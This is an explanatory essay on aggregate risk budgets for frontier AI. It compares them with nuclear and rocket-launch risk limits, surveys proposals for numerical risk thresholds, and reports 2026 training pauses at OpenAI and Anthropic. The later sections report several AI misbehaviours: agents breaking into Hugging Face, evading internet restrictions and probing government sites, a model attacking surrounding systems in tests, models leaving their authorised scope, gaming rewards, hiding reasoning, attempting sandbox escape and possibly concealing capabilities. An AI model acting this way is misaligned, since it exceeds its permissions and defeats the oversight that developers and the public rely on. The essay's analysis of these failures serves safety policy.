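For that week the plant is five times as dangerous as usual, but the probability of core damage over the whole year rises only from 2×10^-5 to about 2.15×10^-5. A limit on risk at any one moment might forbid the work, even though it would use little of a yearly budget. The budget would matter if the plant did this often, since eight such weeks would add about 1.2×10^-5, or 60% of the plant's normal yearly risk.

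AI models also sometimes run with safeguards off, as in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise of July 2026. A rule like (a)(4) would require a developer to estimate the extra risk before such a test and add it to the total. It would not have helped with Anthropic's missing biology filters, because nobody knew they were off.

### Expected casualties

Launch regulators measure collective risk in expected casualties, the number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure, averaged over many repetitions. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the probability of each possible accident by the number of casualties it would cause and adds the results. Suppose a launch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that causes five casualties and a 1 in a million chance of one that causes thirty. The expected casualties are 5×10^-5 plus 3×10^-5, or 8×10^-5. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*,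 a textbook chapter, compares this kind of measure to the average number of people lightning kills each year.

This measure suits a running total because expected numbers can be added together even when accidents share a cause, such as a faulty part that several rockets use.

But the measure treats very different dangers as equal. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1 in 100 million chance of 10,000 casualties both come to 10^-4 expected casualties. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), usually known as RCC 321, therefore sets a separate criterion for catastrophic accidents at US military test ranges. The distinction would matter even more for AI, because the worst outcomes developers consider could kill far more people than a falling rocket.

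### From one limit per hazard to one limit per flight

A launch can harm the public through falling debris, toxic gases or a distant blast wave. The US Code of Federal Regulations used to set a separate limit of 3×10^-5 expected casualties for each of these hazards. A 2016 FAA rule required operators to add the three risks together, and FAA regulations limit the total to 1×10^-4 expected casualties per launch.

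The new total is close to the 9×10^-5 that the three old limits allowed together, but the change affects which launches can go ahead. A rocket with a debris risk of 6×10^-5 and almost no other danger would have failed the old debris limit. A rocket with 2.9×10^-5 from each hazard would have passed all three limits, although its total of 8.7×10^-5 is higher. Both can fly under the combined limit, and an operator can concentrate on whichever hazard is cheapest to reduce.

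The FAA could combine these hazards because all three produce casualties that analysts can count in the same way. For AI, expected deaths could be a common unit for some biological and cyber risks, but they would be a poor measure where the main harm is economic damage or a permanent loss of control.

A combined limit still depends on what counts as one activity. The 2016 rule gave launch and reentry separate risk budgets, so an operator whose vehicle reaches orbit and returns has two budgets. A developer with a separate budget for each training run and each release could increase its total allowed risk in the same way.

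The launch limit is now in Part 450 of the FAA's regulations, cited here from the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial online copy. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* allows an operator to begin a flight only if all the risks to the public satisfy the criteria, and the operator must show this before launch. However, the collective limit still applies to each launch separately.

### How the yearly total grows

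RCC 321 has the same limit of 10^-4 expected casualties to the general public for each mission, and adds a yearly guideline of 3×10^-3. Thirty missions at the limit would use up the yearly figure. The table shows how the total rises for a site with different numbers of launches, chosen for illustration:

| Launches a year | Expected casualties if every flight is at the limit | If every flight is at a third of the limit |
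|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0033 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With 100 launches a year at the limit, the site's total risk would be more than three times the yearly guideline, even though every flight followed the rules. To stay within the guideline, the site would have to keep the average risk per flight below 3×10^-5 expected casualties. The total of 0.01 expected casualties a year is still small, equal to an average of one death or serious injury per century, but a limit on single flights doesn't stop the total from growing as launches increase.

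The yearly guideline is also less binding than the limit on each mission. Under RCC 321, an advisory document, a mission "must" not exceed its limit, but a site "should" not exceed the yearly figure "if annual risk is measured". Sites are expected to review periodically whether their policy for single missions is consistent with the yearly criteria. A site may manage risk using only the yearly figure if it launches often and each mission's risk is about a hundredth of the usual limit.

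A per-flight limit can be derived from a yearly one. In 2014 the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety proposed a limit of 10^-4 per mission, based on conditions at the time, to keep the yearly risk from launches to a third of what conventional aviation poses to people on the ground. If the number of launches triples and the limit stays the same, the permitted yearly risk triples too. A limit on each AI model would have the same flaw unless developers tightened it as they released more models.

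RCC 321 also covers uncertainty in the risk estimate. The 90% confidence range can span several orders of magnitude, so if the estimate is 10^-5, the true risk might reasonably be anywhere from a thousandth of that to many times more. The site should calculate the uncertainty if the estimate is above a third of the limit, but does not need to if it is below. A Space Systems Command manual that the council quotes uses the same threshold to trigger further measures, such as correcting known faults or repeating the analysis on the day of launch.

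A margin of three seems too small for an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. It is more defensible if the estimates err on the high side, as the Range Commanders Council believes its methods typically do. Because the calculation may have missed something, the council also recommends precautions against catastrophic accidents even when the calculated risk is low, such as keeping people out of the area and fitting systems that can end a flight.

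The person in charge of a range can also accept a risk above the limits if the mission is important enough. They must understand the extra risk and its benefits, and the decision requires a formal waiver, preferably before the flight. The waivers provide a record of each exception, but enough exceptions could still use up a yearly budget.

### What these industries have that frontier AI lacks

Nuclear engineers have a great deal of data on smaller failures, such as pumps that don't start and valves that stick, but not on core damage itself. They combine these data into an estimate of how often core damage will occur. The NRC also has a database of common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several pieces of equipment. If the estimate were 10^-4 a year for each reactor, a hundred reactors would average one core damage accident a century, so decades without one would not show that the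 estimate was right.

AI developers could also collect data on small failures, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request or a monitor overlooks an agent that breaks its rules. But these rates may not stay accurate. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that nuclear power is probably the wrong place to look for methods, because its technology changes slowly while a new AI model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete within months. Many AI risks also involve attackers, who can time a failure to do the most harm, which does not happen when a valve wears out, and who will use a weakness in a filter repeatedly once they discover it.

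Nuclear engineers also have models they agree on. Professional societies publish a standard for risk assessments, independent experts review the results, and the NRC has accepted some widely used models as consensus models. Two engineers who assess the same plant might reach different totals, but they would agree on most of the steps. Anthropic's August 2026 formula for misalignment risk has a similar structure, but there is no accepted method for estimating its inputs.

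Both industries answer to a regulator that can refuse permission. A nuclear plant's owner has to justify its methods and data, and the NRC independently judges the whole application. The European Commission has comparable powers over AI models, but neither the EU nor the US states with frontier AI laws have set a figure for acceptable risk. A developer that wanted a numerical limit would have to set it and judge its own compliance.

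Finally, operators can shut down a reactor or postpone a launch, and a range can destroy a rocket that goes off course. Stopping has its own risks, since debris from the destroyed rocket can hurt someone, and the Range Commanders Council wants ranges to assess those risks in advance. AI developers can already stop most of what they do, but they can't shut down copies of a model whose weights other people hold.

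Frontier AI therefore has no agreed models for estimating risk, no regulator that has set a numerical limit on total risk, and only fragments of the data needed. Developers can stop most of their activities, but not all. Setting a limit is a policy choice that a government could make before the science improves. The models and data are harder to supply because nobody can obtain them just by deciding to.

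### What experience with uncertain nuclear models showed

The first nuclear risk estimates were unreliable too. The NRC published the first comprehensive assessment, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Three years later, expert reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but they supported the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. The study had also drawn attention to small coolant leaks and operator mistakes, both of which contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

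This suggests that a risk model can reveal important weaknesses even when its total is unreliable. The maintenance spikes are another example. Plants were complying with their licences, but calculating risk from week to week showed the danger. An AI developer might similarly benefit from calculating a rough total if doing so revealed, for instance, that most of its AI models depended on the same filter.

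In 1995, despite the remaining uncertainty, the NRC decided to use risk assessment more widely alongside its traditional engineering rules, as far as methods and data allowed. The 2018 guide still distinguishes three sources of uncertainty. Engineers may not know the exact failure rate of a component, may have modelled an accident wrongly, or may have left something out. They can handle uncertain failure rates with standard statistics, but for the other two they have to test different assumptions and use judgement.

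The guide also supports one argument that AI developers make for marginal risk. The NRC accepts that an owner has fewer modelling uncertainties when it estimates only the change in risk, because the change affects only part of the plant. Yet for all but the smallest increases, the NRC asks for the total as well, even though the total is more uncertain and should be treated cautiously.

Adding up risk one reactor at a time also has limits, because one event can affect several reactors. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a single earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. Engineers who assess a whole site therefore cannot simply add the figures for its reactors as if they were independent. Separate assessments of AI models that share safeguards have the same weakness.

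Early nuclear risk models had more evidence behind them than AI risk estimates do now. In 1975 engineers had records of how pumps, valves and pipes failed in other industries, and they knew the physics of an overheating core. AI developers have no comparable basis for estimating how likely a model is to deceive them, or how much a terrorist group would gain from its help. A first estimate for AI could be wrong by a much larger factor, and it might also be wrong about which dangers matter most.

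Even after decades of work, risk models still cannot explicitly include the effect of how well an organisation performs, according to the NRC. Anthropic's missing filters were an organisational failure, since the technology worked but nobody checked that it was on. A detailed model of how well the filters blocked dangerous questions would have given the same reassuring figure for all eleven months.

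## Proposals for a numerical limit on acceptable risk

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to decide how much risk from their models would be intolerable. The research organisation SaferAI later examined twelve companies' safety frameworks and found that none stated the limit as a probability of a given harm. Researchers have proposed ways to set such a limit and to estimate a company's risk so that it can be compared with the limit. It remains unsettled whether the estimates are good enough to use and who has the right to choose the limit.

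### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the companies' commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them. Each also agreed to monitor how close its models were to these thresholds, explain how it had chosen them, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its own government "as appropriate".

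Companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold. The UK government repeated this promise in its press release. The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

The text let companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it was possible to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. A company could therefore keep its promise with capability thresholds alone. The thresholds also applied to "a model or system", so even a company that chose a numerical limit would not have needed a combined limit for all its models.

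Twenty-seven nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. Almost a year later, Khlaaf and West (2025) wrote in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that global governance efforts had not yet produced agreement on appropriate risk tolerances for AI. The EU's code of practice, which followed that July, leaves each company to set the numerical limit.

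### What companies set instead

SaferAI's assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria follow a framework that SaferAI had already proposed, so a low score partly reflects how far a company departs from SaferAI's recommendations. The scores also assess companies' written policies rather than their practices, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that SaferAI assessed.

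One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. SaferAI wanted companies to state it as a probability and a severity. All twelve scored below 25%, and even the more specific frameworks left out the probability:

| Company | What the framework states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | What probability of this harm is acceptable |
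| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | The acceptable probability, and any tolerance for loss of control |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | The acceptable probability |
| Google DeepMind | Its capability thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" | What "heightened" and "severe" mean |

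Developers' definitions of severe harm differ widely. Damage of $50 billion from a cyberattack would be 50 times xAI's threshold but below OpenAI's. If both companies announced a 1% yearly risk of severe harm, xAI's 1% would include many attacks that OpenAI's left out.

No company documented how it had chosen its risk tolerance, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. The Seoul commitments had called for companies to explain their choice and seek outside advice. The frameworks also made weaker promises to stop than the Seoul commitments did. OpenAI committed to halting development at its Critical threshold but did not discuss withdrawing models already in use, and xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

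Companies seldom set numbers even for things they can measure. None specified, for example, the highest acceptable success rate for jailbreaks. OpenAI did set a numerical threshold for one capability, AI that improves itself. The threshold includes an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months.

Vague thresholds are hard for outsiders to check. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the complaint that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's original framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Some critics have called for precise quantitative risk thresholds. Pistillo proposes a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Testing for these skills would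 give earlier warning, and companies could share the list. But the list does not measure how much risk each skill adds, so a company could not use it to calculate the total risk of its models.

### Using a risk threshold directly or indirectly

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, appeared a month after the Seoul summit. It gives an example of a possible numerical limit: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not increase by more than Y percentage points. It does not propose values for X and Y.

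A company can apply such a limit directly by estimating a model's risk and, if the estimate exceeds the limit, adding safeguards and estimating again.

A company can also use the limit indirectly, to help it write its other rules in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its researchers estimate that a model with a certain level of laboratory skill would add 1 percentage point if it had no safeguards. A filter that removed 90% of that risk would reduce the increase to 0.1 points, so the company requires such a filter for any model with this level of skill. Before each release, it tests the model's skill and the filter, without having to estimate the chance of an attack again. US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds this way, but other industries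 seldom do.

Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because these deal with the harm itself, but harder to evaluate reliably. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates improve.

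This is a sensible compromise for one model. To track its total risk, the company would also have to record the 0.1-point estimate behind the rule and count it once for every model.

The estimate behind a capability threshold can also go out of date. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds often don't account for outside factors, such as changes in who might attack and how. If twice as many groups wanted to build biological weapons, the risk from the same model could double without any change in its test results. Ten of the twelve companies in SaferAI's assessment scored 10% or less for monitoring such changes.

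### Combining likelihood and severity

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, as launch regulators do. The drawback is that a limit on expected deaths, like the regulators' measure, can treat a small accident and a rare disaster as equal.

The example in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* limits the likelihood of an event of a given severity, and a company could set several such limits for different severities. It might accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for an event with more than 1,000 deaths, but only 1 in 10 million for one with more than a million. The second limit is ten thousand times stricter, for a death toll a thousand times higher.

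The example also limits the *increase* in likelihood but leaves the choice of baseline open. If the baseline is updated with each release, every model gets a new allowance of Y points.

One option is to limit how much risk a developer may add each year, however many releases it makes. *marginal risk is bs* raises this idea, though its author has not seen anybody propose it. But an allowance of 0.3 points a year would add up to 3 points over ten years, so the total would also need a limit.

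### Estimating risk from scenarios

The framework that SaferAI used as its benchmark, by Siméon Campos and colleagues (2025), starts with a risk tolerance and translates it into things a company can measure. The company chooses indicators of risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and indicators of control, such as how often a safeguard works. It pairs levels of risk with the levels of control they require. The company must use risk modelling to show that each pair keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance, with a safety margin. If the company cannot achieve the required level of control, it pauses development or deployment.

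This is the indirect approach with an explicit overall limit. According to the assessment, no company had shown in advance that its pairs of thresholds and safeguards would keep risk below a stated tolerance.

Researchers have also developed a method for calculating the risk itself, which Ziosi and colleagues attribute to Murray and co-authors (2025). An analyst chooses representative scenarios, breaks each into steps, and estimates what would happen without AI. The analyst then uses test results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each step, and combines these estimates statistically into an overall figure. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

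Ziosi and colleagues illustrate this kind of model with ransomware gangs that use AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages to small businesses. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks per group each year | 50 | 80 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2% | 3% |
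| Loss from each success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total yearly loss | $100 million | $240 million |

AI adds $140 million a year to this pre-AI baseline. That figure covers all the AI the gangs use, so a developer would still have to work out its own models' share.

The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate. A company cannot watch criminals at work, so it may have to infer their success rate from a model's test score. If each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors were independent, the total could typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. If all four were wrong by that much in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 81. Assuming a tenfold uncertainty in either direction is therefore fairly modest, even for a common crime.

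### Four ways to derive a limit

A risk estimate is useful for a budget only if there is a limit to compare it with. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 about 98 statements on thresholds. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. They generally agreed that companies or governments should justify their thresholds, but had no consensus on how. There are at least four possible methods.

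AI developers could borrow a numerical limit from an industry that already has one, such as aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety engineers commonly require operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Regulators have used figures like these for decades, so critics could not easily accuse a company that borrowed one of inventing a convenient number.

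But the figures depend on their units, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. Suppose a company applied the aviation limit to each hour that a model was in operation. The limit would allow less than one catastrophe every 100,000 years if the company counted the model once, but almost nine a year if it counted a million copies running around the clock. The company would also have to decide how to adjust a limit meant for plane crashes to events that could kill millions.

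**Weighing harm against benefit.** A company could accept risk as long as the expected harm does not exceed the expected benefit. If a model brought $20 billion a year in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the break-even chance of catastrophe would be 0.2% a year. This method accounts for the benefits lost by refusing a useful model.

However, the limit rises with the company's own forecast of the benefits, so a company that expected $200 billion could accept a 2% chance. The people who benefit may also not be the people who would be harmed. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty, and note that it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. Human extinction has no agreed price, so whoever chose the price would in effect choose the limit. Anthropic's cost-benefit test gives neither a price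 nor a limit.

**Asking the public.** Since the public would bear the risk, a government could ask people how much they would accept. It could use a survey or give a panel of citizens time to question experts. This method addresses consent more directly than the others.

Hardly anyone has experience choosing between a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a million, so people's answers may depend on how the question describes the danger, or on whether it also mentions new medicines. A panel could partly address this by discussing familiar risks for comparison, but the organisers would have to choose which ones. The panel would also represent only one country, while a pandemic or an escaped AI system would spread beyond it.

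**Comparing with background risk.** A company or government could require that AI add only a small fraction to the dangers people already face. US nuclear regulators chose 0.1% for nuclear power plants. This approach gives a definite number and does not require anyone to put a price on a life.

The choice of fraction is a matter of judgement, and the background risk of a global catastrophe is very uncertain. The limit would also allow more risk from AI in a more dangerous world, even though people might then have less reason to accept it.

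### A limit from background risk, worked through

Suppose that causes other than AI have a 1% yearly chance of killing more than a million people in a single event. This figure is invented, like the others in the example. If a government allowed the AI industry to add 0.1% of that risk, the industry's limit would be:

0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5 a year

Five developers with equal shares would each have a limit of 2×10^-6, or 1 in 500,000 a year. If one of them adds up the risk of all its models and gets 10^-6, it appears to be using half of its limit.

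Now suppose the estimate could be ten times too high or ten times too low:

| True yearly risk | Share of the limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 | 5% | Well within the limit |
| 10^-6 | 50% | Within the limit |
| 10^-5 | 500% | Five times over the limit |

The developer cannot tell from its estimate whether it should expand or make drastic cuts. If it considers the three possibilities equally likely, its average risk is 3.7×10^-6, almost twice the limit. The high possibility raises the average much more than the low one reduces it, so a developer's average risk can exceed the limit even when its middle estimate is well below it.

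To stay within the limit even if its estimate were ten times too low, the developer would have to cut its estimated risk by at least 80%, to 2×10^-7 or less. Better evidence could reduce the cut needed, which would give the developer a financial reason to fund research into measuring risk.

The choice of fraction affects the result more than the uncertainty in the estimate does, and better measurement cannot settle that choice. When the space-safety association compared rocket launches with aviation, it used a third rather than 0.1%. Using a third here would raise each developer's limit by a factor of about 333, to roughly 6.7×10^-4. The developer in the example would then pass easily under any of the three estimates.

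### Estimating events that have never happened

A long period without a catastrophe provides surprisingly little evidence that the risk is low. Suppose companies had operated ten frontier models for ten years each, a total of 100 model-years, without a catastrophe. If each model really had a 3% chance of causing one every year, the chance of such a clean record would still be about 5%:

0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%

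By the same standard, a company would need about 300,000 model-years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk was below 10^-5. It would have replaced its models long before then.

For some kinds of misuse, AI researchers can estimate each step separately, as nuclear engineers do, because they can run trials to see how much a model helps a novice and can study past attacks. Loss of control is harder to estimate. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data, so analysts may have to ask experts for estimates, and researchers have barely studied how well this works for frontier AI.

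The tests may also be misleading. SaferAI warns in its assessment that advanced AI systems might conceal dangerous capabilities, whereas a faulty valve works no better when an inspector is present. An analyst who used a model's test results to estimate the risk of deception would already be assuming that the model had not deceived the testers.

Companies also benefit from a low estimate. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate their risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. In the worked example, a developer whose honest estimate was 3×10^-6 would have to cut back. Halving one uncertain input would lower the estimate to 1.5×10^-6, and the developer would meet the limit. An outsider would find it hard to prove the lower input wrong.

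### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not establish that a company was entitled to take it. Airline passengers choose to fly, but an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used the company's models, did not share in its profits and lived under a different government.

A LessWrong post, *How I think developers of frontier AI systems and regulators*, describes a hypothetical case in which Anthropic or an independent evaluator estimates a 1% chance that the company's safety measures will fail on a model powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. If failure meant extinction, a 1% chance would equal about 80 million expected deaths. The company would be accepting this risk based on what the post calls a "subjective judgment", possibly its own.

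*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. It points out that food and drug manufacturers do not have the final word on the safety of their own products. It also argues that, besides testing models, independent bodies should help set the thresholds and monitor how close companies are to them.

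Their example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed the company's "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks in spring 2025. Google said it had accelerated its work on safeguards and that a later version might reach the full threshold within months. The alert threshold resembles the trigger level that a risk budget would need. Newman and colleagues welcome Google's openness, but object that Google alone decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

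There is less agreement on who should decide instead. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds. Most participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted several groups to set the thresholds, rather than governments alone. Khlaaf and West call for democratic deliberation about acceptable levels of harm to human life.

Each of these would be better than a company deciding privately, but none fully solves the problem. A national regulator cannot consent on behalf of other countries, and an international agreement could take years. The survey is also weak evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask participants that question and may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

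If a company sets its own limit in the meantime, publishing the figure would let people outside the company know what risk it had accepted on their behalf and object, though it would not give the company the right to impose that risk.

### False precision and implied numbers

Some researchers worry that a bad numerical limit would be worse than none. Ziosi and colleagues explain that numbers are easier to compare and add than words, but can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They consider this a particular danger when people use numbers to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources, and an aggregate budget would do both.

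For example, a company's managers might see that they had used 0.8 points of a 1-point budget and treat the other 0.2 as permission to take more risk. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure might be as low as 0.08 or as high as 8. Managers told only that the risk was "uncertain and possibly serious" might have been more careful.

The usual reply is that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it states how much. SaferAI's assessment argues that a company that states no tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and that this implicit tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine. An explicit tolerance would also make it obvious if the company later weakened its standards.

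In the earlier cost-benefit example, a company that released the model for its $20 billion in benefits would be acting as if the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe were below 0.2%. The company might never have discussed that figure, and might even have rejected it if asked.

Implied numbers can also contradict each other. Suppose a company refuses to spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that its engineers expect to lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Refusing implies that avoiding a catastrophe is worth less than $200 billion to the company. If it then spends $50 million a year on another safeguard with the same expected effect, that implies a value of more than $500 billion. The company could have bought the cheaper safeguard instead and saved $30 million a year, but it would notice this only if it compared the figures.

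The reply is limited because a decision usually implies only that a number is above or below some level, and a company may have made the decision for legal or commercial reasons without considering the risk. The implied numbers may also be inaccurate. The reply still weakens the case for avoiding numbers altogether, because words such as "low" lead to the same releases and hide the same uncertainty.

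Much of the danger of false precision comes from reducing an estimate to a single figure. Ziosi and colleagues note that established risk management does not require a single figure. A company could publish a range and commit in advance to comparing the upper end with its limit. The managers in the example would then have a range of 0.08 to 8 points. Because the upper end exceeds their budget of 1, they would not have 0.2 points left.

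## What made developers cut back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed AI training for safety reasons in 2026. Most of these cutbacks followed an incident or a worrying test result, and neither company justified any of them with a figure for its total risk. Anthropic came closest to reasoning about its total risk in April, when it concluded that its exposure as a company was growing faster than its defences.

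Many of the cutbacks affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The tasks take place in software "environments", where the model can often run code or use other tools. A model can therefore do harm during training if its environment has an unintended route to the internet.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

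Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the breach and early evidence that Astra, which had played no part in the breach, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already announced on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

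After the two weeks, smaller training runs and evaluations continued under stricter controls. Other research and work on customer-facing products also continued, according to Fortune (2026). The largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it because new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI does not say in its account who made that decision. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

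OpenAI restarted the run because it had become more confident in its safeguards, which now included stronger isolation from the internet and wider monitoring. It had not found Astra to be less dangerous, and four days later it confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. In a test based on the breach, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did. A company with a risk budget would also have had to check whether the run fitted under the limit together with everything else the company was doing before restarting it.

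OpenAI's new monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff therefore know in advance when to stop, whereas OpenAI worked out its August pauses only after the breach. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

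### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped a wider range of work in late September, when it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it instead to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Both reports date from the first days of the pause, so they do not show how long it lasted.

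News emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

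Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. A good result for one version is evidently weak evidence about the next, so a developer keeping a running total of risk would need a new estimate for every version. Shelving the release also did not reduce the risk from any further use of GPT-6.1 Astra inside OpenAI.

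### Anthropic's cutbacks before and after its incidents

Anthropic made two large cutbacks in April, before it discovered the cyber incidents it disclosed in July. It described both cutbacks in its August post about the incidents.

One was Anthropic's company-wide effort to improve security. Claude Mythos Preview had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a much larger scale, and the company was adding computing infrastructure quickly. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reassigned some researchers from training, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

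Of the two companies, Anthropic came closer to acting on aggregate risk, because it was responding to the growth of its activities as a whole. But it did not publish a measure of its exposure, so outsiders cannot tell how far that exposure had risen or what level Anthropic would have accepted.

In the other April cutback, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. It had been building them faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those before reinstating them.

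A backlog of unchecked environments is much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe, and a company could set a limit on it today. The count would measure how much work might be dangerous, but not the degree of danger. Anthropic had also reacted to a problem in a single model that February, when it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards.

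The August cutbacks were a direct response to the cyber incidents. Anthropic suspended outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks, which made it the second of the leading developers to disclose a training pause (Nolan, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which it runs models.

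By 31 August the evaluations and most of the RL training had resumed. Anthropic said it restarted them because a classifier could now block escape attempts before they ran, and because outside evaluators had to follow new practices, such as verifying before each evaluation that the test system was properly sealed. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until Anthropic had updated the classifier. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not name who approved the restarts.

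In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. A running total of risk based on those checks would probably have given the company no reason to cut back before the incidents became known.

### A delay with no incident behind it

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as a precaution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30th. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.

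Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that it denied any security incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved.

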